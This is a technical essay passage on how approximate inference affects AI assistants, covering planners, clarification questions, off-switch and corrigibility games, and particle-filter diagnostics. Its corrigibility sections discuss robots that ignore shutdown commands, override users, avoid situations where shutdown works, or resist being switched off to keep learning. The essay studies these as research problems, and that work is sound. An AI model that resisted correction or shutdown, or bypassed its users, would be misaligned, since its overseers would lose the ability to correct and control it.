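An assistant that watches the user while helping also affects what it sees. The user model in CLIPS covers both parties' actions, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against using the assistant's own actions to update its belief about the user's goal. If the assistant has not yet moved, it could infer that the user has a goal that requires no help.

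Suppose the joint plan for a hot-water bottle in the kitchen has the assistant stand still only 10 per cent of the time, while the plans for the other goals have it stand still half the time. If the assistant treated its own inaction as evidence, two idle steps would raise the probability of tea from 0.22 to 0.78. The assistant would then have less reason to help with the bottle, and each further idle step would count as more evidence for tea. CLIPS avoids this by treating its own actions as interventions, so it multiplies in the likelihood of the user's actions but not of its own.

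This correction is harder to apply when the user and the assistant move the same object. In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds its own steering towards the goal it has inferred. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa described this in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) as a weighted average:

motion = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

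The weight α usually rises with the robot's confidence. Siddarth Jain and Brenna Argall, in *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (2019), measure confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely goals.

Suppose tea is on the left and the hot-water bottle is on the right. The user wants the bottle and pushes right, while the robot pushes left with equal force. Let α be the gap between the probabilities the robot assigns to tea and to the bottle. The arm moves left whenever α is above 0.5, that is, when the robot assigns tea a probability above 0.75. Now suppose the robot infers the goal from the arm's movement and treats each step towards a goal as three times as likely if the user wants that goal than if the user wants the other.

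- If tea starts at 0.70, α is 0.4 and the arm moves slowly right. The probability of tea falls to 0.44, and the robot starts to help with the bottle.
- If tea starts at 0.80, α is 0.6 and the arm moves slowly left. The probability of tea rises to 0.92 after one step and 0.97 after two, although the user is still pushing right.

A small approximation error near 0.75 can therefore determine whether the robot corrects itself or becomes certain of the wrong goal. The robot can avoid this by inferring the goal from the joystick instead of the arm. Two pushes to the right would then lower the probability of tea from 0.80 to 0.31.

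The joystick input that the robot uses as evidence depends partly on the robot's own help, because people react to what the robot does. A user whose arm is drifting the wrong way might push harder, or let go and wait. If the robot treats a released joystick as agreement, it becomes more confident without good reason. Dragan and Srinivasa discuss this loop between the prediction and the user's behaviour as a challenge for shared control.

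Help can also prevent the user from providing evidence. If the kitchen assistant starts making tea as soon as the kettle is full, the user may stop to object or accept the tea. Either way, the assistant never sees the user open the bedroom cupboard, the most informative action.

The CLIPS experiments leave this loop out. The assistant watched the user first, fixed its belief, and only then began to help.

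### Planners that give a question no value

The CLIPS decision rule is a version of QMDP, a planning shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Each Qᵢ is the cost of a plan made by someone who knows the goal. Averaging these costs accounts for uncertainty about the current action but not about later ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rule omits actions taken to gather information, such as asking questions.

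Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg (2019), in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces*, illustrate the problem with a small example. A player faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 10. The player can also listen or wait. Listening loses 2 points and indicates the right door 85 per cent of the time, while waiting loses 1 point and provides no information. Rewards lose 5 per cent of their value with each step.

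| Action | True value | QMDP value |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | 4.65 | 7.5 |
| Wait | 3.42 | 8.5 |

QMDP assumes that the player will know where the tiger is after either action and will then earn 10, which is worth 9.5 when discounted by one step. Subtracting the penalty for each action gives 7.5 for listening and 8.5 for waiting, so QMDP recommends waiting. The player learns nothing by waiting, so the same calculation would recommend it again.

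A designer can end up with QMDP without choosing it. One popular planner, POMCP, starts from a set of particles that represents the current belief. It repeatedly picks a particle, simulates a series of actions and observations, and adds the result to a tree of possible futures. Each branch stores the particles that produced exactly that history, and the planner uses them as its belief at that point. This works when there are few possible observations. But if an observation is a real number, such as a distance, no two simulations produce the same one. Each branch then contains a single particle, so the planner treats that particle's state as certain.

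Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, proved that a modified version of a related planner, POMCP-DPW, converges to the QMDP values in such problems. After n simulations, the error is at most

C / n^(1/(10d − 7))

where d is the planning depth and C is a constant. This error is the distance from the QMDP value, so more computing power brings the planner closer to the wrong answer.

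Several planners were tested on two problems, Light Dark and Sub Hunt. In Light Dark, a player on a number line must stop at 0 but can see its position clearly only near a light at 10. Stopping at 0 adds 100 to the score, stopping anywhere else subtracts 100, and each step subtracts 1. The best strategy is to walk to the light first, even if that means walking away from the target. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can use active sonar to find its target, at the risk of alerting it. The scores are averages over 1,000 simulations.

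| Planner | Light Dark | Sub Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 |
| POMCP-DPW | −7.3 | 28.3 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 |
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 |

In POMCP-DPW and DESPOT, the simulated beliefs collapse to single particles, and both planners score about the same as QMDP. POMCPOW and PFT-DPW keep many particles at each branch and weight them by how well they explain the simulated observation, so their simulated beliefs still include the player's remaining uncertainty. All the planners received their current belief from a separate particle filter, so the large differences in score come from the beliefs inside the planner. An assistant could have an accurate posterior over its user's goals and still fail to ask, because its planner simulates a future in which the doubt soon disappears.

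Grouping similar observations is a simpler fix, but it is less reliable. It raised POMCP to 61.1 in Light Dark, the best score there, but left it at 28.0 in Sub Hunt, where each observation is eight numbers. In a test of changing lanes in traffic, DESPOT scored 36.0 against POMCPOW's 30.9, because the car could learn enough about the other drivers without doing anything special, which made collapse inside the planner harmless.

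An assistant that simulates a user's replies in ordinary language would face a similar problem. It will seldom generate the same sentence twice, and a planner that compares replies word for word treats "Tea, please" and "a cup of tea would be nice" as different observations. If the planner places each simulated reply in its own branch, even a vague reply seems to settle the user's goal completely. The assistant could avoid this by offering a few fixed answers, or by weighting each goal by how likely a user with that goal would be to give the reply.

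Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, proved that weighting works for a broad class of problems. With C particles and a planning depth of D, the probability that the estimated values are far from the true ones is at most proportional to

C^D × exp(−tC)

where t depends on the problem and the accuracy required. The bound does not depend directly on how many states or observations are possible. It is useful only above a certain number of particles, though. If t is 0.1 and D is 3, the expression is about 45 with 100 particles, which guarantees nothing, but about 0.0000025 with 300. The more unusual an observation can be under the prior compared with the true state, the smaller t becomes, and the more particles the planner needs.

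### What each approximation costs

An assistant may have a poor model of its user, too few particles and a short-sighted planner at once. In *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, Tan and Xu (2026) bounded each fault's contribution to regret, here the reward lost compared with the best possible policy. Their planner looks d steps ahead while tracking how its belief would change, then uses QMDP values after that. Their bound on the total regret over T steps is the sum of four terms.

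| Source of the loss | How the term behaves |
|---|---|
| Learning how the environment works | Grows as T^(3/4), so the loss per step shrinks over time |
| Tracking the belief with J particles | Loss per step shrinks as J^(−1/(2κ)), where κ is at least 1 |
| Estimating values from N simulations | Loss per step shrinks as N^(−1/2) |
| Using QMDP values after d steps | Loss per step shrinks as γ^(d+1), where γ discounts future rewards |

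The QMDP term is also proportional to a quantity Ξ, the largest value over all beliefs b of

Σ b(s) max Q(s, a) − max Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

The first term is the average reward if the assistant could pick the best action for each state, and the second is the average reward if it has to pick one action for all of them. The difference is again the value of information, so QMDP loses most where knowing the goal would help most. For the choice of what to fetch in the kitchen, the difference under the exact posterior is 10 − 4.9 = 5.1.

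Tan and Xu checked the terms separately on a version of the tiger problem. Going from 8 to 512 particles cut the tracking error from 0.144 to 0.012. Looking 12 steps ahead instead of none cut the QMDP error from 0.314 to 0.022. To bring every computational error below 0.05, the planner needed 64 particles, 64 simulations and nine steps of lookahead. Extra particles could not have made up for a short lookahead, because the QMDP term does not depend on the number of particles.

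The theorem applies only when the hidden state keeps changing, as the tiger's position did in this experiment, so the bound does not cover the kitchen user's fixed goal. Tan and Xu treat fixed hidden contexts separately and show that QMDP loses little once the evidence identifies the context. Their limit on the loss is 4γVρ/(1 − γ)², where V is the largest possible value and ρ is the chance of picking the wrong context. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 360Vρ, so it guarantees nothing until ρ falls below about one in 360.

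In another test, the planner had the exact belief but had to give up a reward to learn anything. There were two possible contexts. Choosing the action that matched the actual context earned a reward of 1 and revealed nothing, while a "sense" action earned nothing but indicated the context with a given accuracy. The table shows the average reward for different depths of lookahead.

| Accuracy of sensing | Depth 0 or 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Best possible |
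|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| 75% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| 85% | 0.500 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.722 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.794 | 0.798 |

At depth 0, which is plain QMDP, and at depth 1, the planner never senses and does no better than guessing. It needs to look further ahead when the information is less reliable, because a single observation may not be enough to change what it does. An assistant would therefore need a deeper search when its users give vague answers. But the search tree grows exponentially with depth, so Tan and Xu used depth 0 in their own experiments with neural networks.

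They also measured how often a missing particle causes a wrong decision. An item is in one of 32 boxes, all equally likely, and an observation then reveals exactly which one. The filter draws J particles from the prior before the observation. If none of them is in the right box, the assistant opens a wrong one. With K boxes, this happens with probability

(1 − 1/K)^J

| Particles | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
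|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wrong decision | 0.776 | 0.602 | 0.362 | 0.131 | 0.017 |

The rates in 10,000 simulated runs matched the formula closely. With as many particles as boxes, the assistant still fails more than a third of the time, even though the observation leaves no doubt.

In the box test, a filter that misses the right box gives every particle a weight of zero, so a designer could easily detect the failure. The kitchen filter's failure was harder to detect because its effective sample size stayed high. Tan and Xu reproduced this case by giving wrong boxes a likelihood of one in a million instead of zero. With eight particles, the effective sample size averaged 81 per cent of its maximum, even though 77 per cent of the runs had missed the item.

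### Asking when the answer would change the action

An assistant can also estimate the value of a question directly, without a deep search. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that does this with language models. In its question-answering version, it goes through four steps each time the user says something:

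1. A language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means, based on the conversation and the previous list.
2. The model scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the system scales the scores to add up to one.
3. The model suggests five questions. For each question, it simulates one reply per hypothesis, updates the belief, drafts a response and scores the response against the hypotheses.
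4. The system asks the best question if its expected score, minus the cost of asking and answering, is higher than the score for responding straight away.

A question or reply carries no penalty up to a word limit the user chooses, and beyond that limit the penalty rises with length. If the user can correct a bad response, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of that correction to the value of responding at once.

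The researchers first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions with more than one reasonable interpretation. A language model played the user, and another graded the final answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a common method that prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. The information-gain method has the model ask the question that should most reduce its uncertainty.

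| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, highest word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low enough | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| ReAct, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| ReAct, given the right answer | 0 | 0.619 |

The comparison with information gain supports the case for value of information. Both methods represent the user's intent in the same way, but the information-gain method kept asking after its answers had stopped improving. REVOIR's advantage over ReAct is much less clear. With about four questions each, REVOIR scored 0.544 and ReAct scored 0.541. ReAct with 20 samples used more computation than REVOIR but beat it at every word limit. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR beat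 every version of ReAct.

When the simulated user could correct an answer, REVOIR with the small model relied on the user to do so and needed only two to four questions and corrections in total. The other methods needed more than before. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that an assistant often doesn't need to ask first if the user can easily correct a mistake.

The other benchmark, ADAPT, has the assistant cook in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given examples from some users, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of those users' preferences and 56.0 per cent of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked five times as many questions. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 per cent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions. The figures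 for the trained model and the always-ask assistant come from an earlier paper. REVOIR was at a disadvantage because it had to ask all its questions before it began to cook.

Longer reasoning did not lead models to ask more questions. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before responding. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra effort to write a better answer, not to check whether they have understood the question. The experiment did not measure confidence, so we cannot tell whether more reasoning made the models more confident in one interpretation or just less likely to ask.

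### The value of information under a false belief

A value-of-information rule inherits the errors in the belief it uses. REVOIR simulates replies only from users who fit one of its five hypotheses. If the kitchen assistant's hypotheses cover only tea, coffee and soup, no simulated user asks for a hot-water bottle. The assistant estimates the value of a question at 2.5, as the particle filter did, and makes tea. If all five hypotheses are different wordings of "wants tea", every simulated reply leads to the same drink, so the estimated value of asking is zero.

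The rule also undervalues open questions, which would help most. Asking "What would you like?" instead of "Tea, coffee or soup?" encourages the user to name something the assistant has not thought of. But the simulated users only want those three things, so the assistant estimates the same value for both questions.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that information never has negative value for an assistant that updates by Bayes' rule and picks the best action from a fixed set. They assume that replies follow the distribution the assistant expects, but real replies depend on what the user wants. The kitchen assistant assigns a probability of almost zero to a user asking for a hot-water bottle, when the probability under the exact posterior is about three in four.

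The same problem affects the assistant's estimate of how likely the user is to correct it. To save computation, REVOIR sets this probability to one minus the weight of the top hypothesis. When tea has a weight of 0.88, the estimate is 12 per cent, but 78 per cent of these users want something other than tea. The estimate can also be too high. If the hypotheses are five equally weighted wordings of "wants tea", it is 80 per cent, even though all five mean the same thing.

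Handling a correction from the user is a separate problem from asking for one, and REVOIR is better placed than a particle filter to recover once the user gives one. It asks the language model for new hypotheses after every message and recalculates all the weights, so a user who mentions a hot-water bottle can add it to the hypotheses. In a filter without rejuvenation, a goal with no particles keeps zero probability whatever the user says, so even the value of 7 for asking would be too high.

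The value-of-information rule fails only when a false belief makes the assistant overlook a difference that would change its action. An assistant that is wrongly certain the user wants tea rather than coffee will still switch on the kettle, and asking which drink the user wants would not change that. A rule that has the assistant ask until its uncertainty is low enough does not distinguish such harmless doubts from serious ones.

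The REVOIR experiments do not test that case directly. The researchers checked that REVOIR still worked when the simulated user was inattentive, which changes how the user replies but not whether the user's real intent is among the five hypotheses. In the kitchen example, if the assistant kept just 3 per cent of its belief for goals that are not on its list, the probability of tea would fall below 0.85 and the assistant would ask instead.

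## Whether a falsely certain assistant accepts correction

An assistant that starts making tea without asking does little harm if the user can stop it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In an assistance game, a robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to accept correction or shutdown, and false certainty weakens that reason.

### The off-switch game

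*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to one decision. The robot has a plan whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

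A rational human allows the plan only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's belief. Without the human's decision, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative. It is zero if the robot is certain whether the plan is good or bad, and positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either and treats the human's choice as evidence about U. If it expects the human to press the switch at random, it gains nothing by waiting.

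In the kitchen, let the plan be to make tea, with U at +10 if the user wants tea and −10 otherwise.

| Belief | Probability of tea | Act | Stop | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that missed the hot-water bottle | 0.88 | 7.5 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Exact posterior | 0.22 | −5.5 | 0 | 2.2 |

Waiting is worth only 1.2 more than acting under the filter's estimate, but 7.8 more under the exact posterior. If the penalty for waiting is between those two figures, an assistant using the filter makes the tea, while one using the exact posterior does not. With the exact posterior, the assistant waits if the penalty is at most 2.2 and drops the plan if it is higher.

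The user may also make mistakes. Suppose they give the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever their goal. If p is the probability of tea, waiting is better than acting by 10 × (1 − p − ε), so the assistant should wait only if it expects to be wrong more often than the user. By the filter's estimate, the assistant has a 12 per cent chance of being wrong, so it would override a user who errs 15 per cent of the time. Under the exact posterior, it would wait for the same user. If every particle were on tea, the assistant would override any user with a nonzero chance of error.

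An approximate fit can also make the robot undervalue deferring to the human. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the human is rational, the gain from deferring is 0.083. If a factorised fit shrinks the variance to 0.19, as in the earlier example with two correlated rewards, the gain falls to 0.0016, about a fiftieth of what it should be.

### Changing only the approximation

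Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, tested how a robot's method of approximate inference affects whether it defers to a human. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot learned the human's tastes from 30 noisy choices, then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. The researchers compared a single best estimate, two bell-curve approximations and sampling from the full posterior.

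The robot with the single estimate never deferred. The other three made similar decisions, and the one that used sampling came closest to the best choice. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an approximate account of uncertainty is much better than none. However, the posterior in their test is a skewed bell curve with one peak, so none of the approximations could drop an entire goal as a particle filter can. They also prove that if communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

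### How a collapsed belief reads "not tea"

Suppose the user notices the assistant reaching for the teabags and says "not tea". Let the probability of those words be 0.02 if the user wants tea and 0.9 if they want anything else. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Goal | Exact, before | Exact, after | Filter, before | Filter, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Coffee | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
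| Soup | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Hot-water bottle | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant with the filter obeys the correction and misreads it. It stops making tea, but its best guess is now soup.

Further corrections don't help. If the user rejects soup in the same way, coffee becomes the filter's most probable goal, at 0.71. If they then reject coffee, they have rejected each of the three remaining goals once, so the reductions cancel out and tea returns to 0.88. The assistant acts without asking at 0.85, so it makes the tea the user refused at the start. After the same three corrections, the exact posterior probability of the hot-water bottle is 0.99.

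A more certain assistant would carry on despite the correction. The words "not tea" divide the odds of tea by 45, so if the assistant's probability of tea starts above 0.978, it stays above 0.5. If every particle is on tea, the assistant in effect assumes the user misspoke, and the probability stays at 1 whatever the user says.

### When disobedience helps

There are good reasons not to make an assistant obey every order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. They studied robots that infer a person's preferences from the orders they receive, then act on those preferences. They proved that a robot with the correct model and the exact posterior does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and better unless the human is perfectly rational.

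The advantage over always obeying can disappear when the robot's model of what people care about is wrong. In simulations, robots whose models were missing some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than robots with the correct model, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

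They also proved that such a robot follows an order only if some preference it considers would make that order the best choice. By analogy, a filter left with only tea, coffee and soup has no reason to obey "bring me the hot-water bottle". This is an analogy because the faults differ: the robot's model was missing features, whereas the filter's model includes the bottle but the computation lost it.

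One of Milli and colleagues' results concerns approximation, and it favours a crude method. A robot that acts on the preferences that make the human's orders most likely, ignoring the prior, follows the first order whenever any preference could justify it. A robot using the exact method may not, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. This result is compatible with the finding that a robot with a single estimate never defers, because the two robots face different decisions. Milli and colleagues' robot has already heard the order and can fit its estimate to it, while the robot in the off-switch game must decide whether to let the human give one.

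An assistant may also know something the user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. If the assistant always waits for approval, the average payoff is 1. If it runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code, which can crash the computer, the average is 1.75. An assistant that bypasses the user therefore isn't necessarily falsely certain. But the best strategy depends on what each party really knows, and a collapsed filter overstates what the assistant knows.

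### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that proofs that a robot will defer to humans fail when people most need an off switch. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, and no strategy gives the human a positive average result.

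Adding a shutdown command changes nothing if the robot decides whether to follow it, because the faulty robot still expects to gain by continuing. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the command, the human can get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any robot that disobeys. But if the robot can avoid the situation where the command works, the average can become negative again.

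Carey's faulty robot updates correctly within a wrong model, so applying the argument to a falsely certain filter is again an inference. The first step does apply to both robots, because the earlier theorems require a correct posterior and neither robot has one. Carey also notes that exact reasoning over all possible values is intractable, so designers will need approximations that preserve everything the robot may later need to learn.

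Carey's robot would repeat its mistake no matter how carefully it recalculated, but recalculating could help the kitchen assistant. Its model still gives the hot-water bottle a probability of 0.74, so if the assistant has kept a record of the user's actions, a correction could prompt it to redo the calculation and recover the lost goal.

### Better priors, lasting uncertainty or a duty to stop

One reply is to start with a prior broad enough to include what people really want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of this approach. Russell describes a system that starts from a weak prior and gradually converges. Yudkowsky answers that if a rule meant to make the system learn from people leads it to the wrong values, it will pursue those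 values and resist shutdown.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* adds that a system that has learned all it can has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning. These objections concern the prior and the learning rule, not approximation. A collapsed filter can put an assistant in the same state much sooner, without the evidence to justify it. A broad prior does not prevent this. In the kitchen example, the prior included the hot-water bottle, but ten random draws usually missed it.

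Another reply is to keep the assistant's uncertainty accurate and accept less than perfect obedience. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that a robot that asks permission before picking up each mug would be useless. They show that a robot may ignore a shutdown command if the game has many rounds or the human makes mistakes. If asking has a downside, the robot may act without asking first, but it still shuts down when told. In their examples, the robots that ignored a command usually paused or did something cautious instead of continuing the plan the human had rejected. But those robots learned from the rejection, which a filter with every particle on tea could not do.

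Designers can also make stopping independent of what the assistant believes about the goal. Carey suggests a small, verified module that shuts the system down on command, even if the rest of the program is faulty. The system must also have no incentive to disable the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) sets separate objectives for deferring to humans and preserving their access to the off switch, and ranks both strictly above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an AI's existing goal so that the AI accepts updates to it, whether or not that goal is to serve the human.

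With such a duty, the kitchen assistant would stop at "not tea" even if it gave tea a probability of 1. The duty would not correct the belief, so the assistant still wouldn't know what to bring. Stopping is also not always the right response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the duty to specified circumstances for a similar reason.

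### Corrigible assistance in one round

A robot can be impossible to correct even if it calculates its posterior exactly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds one block, then the robot adds another. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

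A robot that assumes the human plays as if alone takes a block at the side as evidence for A, because the side is the only correct move for A but one of two correct moves for B. The block doubles the odds of A, raising its probability from b to 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the human instead starts on top, the robot infers B and completes it at the side, so a human who wants A has no move that will produce it.

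The solution is for the robot to assume that the human has anticipated how such a literal-minded robot, with some randomness in its choices, would respond. Suppose b is 0.2, the literal robot's rationality parameter is 1, and each block scores +1 if correct and −1 if not. These are the team scores the human can expect:

| Human wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
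| Shape B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational human therefore plays the side only for A and the top only for B, so the first move reveals the goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy in what they call action-separable games, where each goal has its own set of revealing moves and the human loses no reward by using them. The proof covers the limit of perfect rationality and assumes that both players know the robot's prior. The signal is weaker when the human is less rational. If the human's rationality parameter is 5, a block at the side raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.71. If it is 1, the probability rises only to 0.31, and the robot still builds B.

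In the block example, the method works from any prior strictly between 0 and 1, so it can correct a robot that starts out very confident and wrong. But to anticipate the robot's response, the human must know what it believes, and a user at home cannot see which particles a filter has kept.

The method also cannot restore a goal with zero probability, because it still updates by Bayes' rule. If the human wanted a third shape not on the list, the robot would treat the first block as proof of A or B. The literal-minded robot would at least remain unsure after a block at the side.

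## Tests that reveal a failed approximation

An assistant can't tell from its belief alone that the approximation has dropped a goal, because the remaining probabilities still add up to one. A test has to compare the belief with something else, which can be the user's next action or a second run of the calculation while the assistant is working. Before deployment, the designer can also test the assistant on simulated users whose goals are known.

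### What effective sample size measures

Designers usually monitor a particle filter by its effective sample size. This is meant to be the number of draws from the exact posterior that would be as accurate as the filter's N weighted particles. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace how that idea became the usual formula. The definition is

N × (variance of an average over N exact draws) / (variance of the filter's weighted average)

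Neither variance can normally be computed, so the derivation omits the bias of the weighted average and approximates its variance with the first terms of a series. The result is N / (1 + V), where V is the variance of the importance weights, scaled so that they average one. Estimating V from the particles' normalised weights w gives N Σ w² − 1, and the expression becomes 1 / Σ w².

The formula therefore depends only on how much the weights of the current particles vary. In the kitchen run that included the hot-water bottle, V rises to 5.4 when the user opens the bedroom cupboard, so the effective sample size is 10 / 6.4, or 1.6. In the earlier run that missed the bottle, opening the cupboard leaves V unchanged, because every weight is multiplied by the same factor of 0.02, which normalising cancels.

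Over all possible draws from the prior, the weights after the three actions have a variance of 10.2, so ten particles are worth about 0.9 of an exact draw, but the usual formula gives 6.4 for the run that missed the bottle. The formula can't go below one, a limit that Elvira and colleagues call a major defect. In their tests on bell curves, it always overstated the true effective sample size when the proposal was centred in the wrong place, and the gap grew with the distance. When the proposal was too wide, the formula sometimes understated the size, so a low value doesn't prove that the filter has failed.

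Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that effective sample size can completely fail to detect missing parts of a distribution. If a sampler reproduces part of the target distribution perfectly and never visits the rest, all its weights are equal and its effective sample size is at its maximum, however much is missing. In one of Xu's tests, a sampler that missed 87 per cent of the distribution had an effective sample size of 99 per cent of its draws. Neural samplers that had learned only two of eight peaks scored between 91 and 97 per cent.

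Effective sample size is still useful for deciding when to resample and for comparing proposals. In *Learning to Bias*, Srivastava and Darve (2026) use it only to measure how efficient a proposal is. They judge the belief itself partly by how well it predicts the next observation.

### The probability of the next action

The predictive probability is the probability the belief gave to the user's next action before the user took it. A particle filter can compute it with almost no extra computation, as the weighted average of the likelihoods before normalising. For the bedroom cupboard, the filter that missed the hot-water bottle gives 0.02, while the exact belief gives 0.056.

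This is a weak signal. The action is only 2.8 times as probable under the exact belief, and all three actions together are 3.7 times as probable. The assistant also doesn't have the 0.056 to compare against, so it has to judge whether 0.02 is suspicious by itself. If the user model allows ten unusual actions with a probability of 0.02 each, users will take one of them a fifth of the time, and each time would trigger an alarm set at 0.02.

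Pooling results from many users strengthens the evidence. Suppose a designer records whether each user who fills the kettle then opens the cupboard. The exact belief predicts that 5.6 per cent will do so, and the faulty one predicts 2 per cent. Each user adds an average of 0.023 to the log odds between the two, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 130 users. This test can expose a proposal that always omits the bottle, but too late to help any of those users.

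The assistant's response to the alarm matters as much as the alarm. In *On particle filters applied to electricity load forecasting*, Launay, Philippe and Lamarche (2018) treat an observation as missing if the effective sample size falls below a thousandth of the number of particles. This suits electricity demand, which keeps changing, because a real shift will show up in later observations. If the user's goal is fixed, the same rule could discard the best evidence. An assistant that ignored the cupboard would give tea a probability of 0.80, even with all four goals on its list. A better response to a surprising action is to draw new goals and check them against the whole record.

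### Ranking real actions among simulated ones

Another test of a filter's predictions does not require knowing how surprising each observation should be. *Adapting the Number of Particles in Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (Elvira, Míguez and Djurić, 2015) describes a filter that generates K fictitious observations from its prediction before each real one arrives, then counts how many are smaller than the real one. If the prediction is right, the real value is another draw from the same distribution, so the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to K.

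One count is not enough evidence, so the method collects W counts and uses a chi-squared test to check whether they are spread evenly. The p-value is low when the counts bunch together more than chance would explain. If it falls below a lower threshold, the filter doubles the number of particles, and if it rises above an upper threshold, the filter halves the number.

Elvira and colleagues tried this on the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model, with K = 7 and W = 20. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

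| Thresholds for the p-value | Average particles | Squared error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of particles | 32,768 | 1.52 | 6,201 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 8,729 | 1.53 | 1,532 |
| 0.25 and 0.65 | 2,197 | 3.76 | 131 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 451 | 4.65 | 67 |

The test saved three quarters of the computing time with almost no loss of accuracy. But lowering both thresholds by 0.05 more than doubled the error, so a designer has to tune them on a problem where the truth is known. The average p-value can't be used to detect this error, since it was 0.48 with the good thresholds and 0.49 with the lower ones. It stayed nearly the same because the filter adds particles whenever the p-value drops. In another simulation with a fixed number of particles, the p-value was very low when the filter performed badly.

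The proof assumes that observations are continuous and the model is correct. With discrete actions, some fictitious actions will match the real one, and the assistant has to break these ties at random. The bigger obstacle in the kitchen example is that the window requires 20 observations, but the example has only three actions. The designer could instead collect one count from each of many users.

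### The largest weights

The Pareto k-hat statistic looks at the few largest importance ratios, which are the exact posterior divided by the proposal, up to a constant. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take S draws and pick out the largest S/5 or 3√S ratios, whichever is fewer. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these. For positive k, the chance that a ratio exceeds a large value r then falls roughly as

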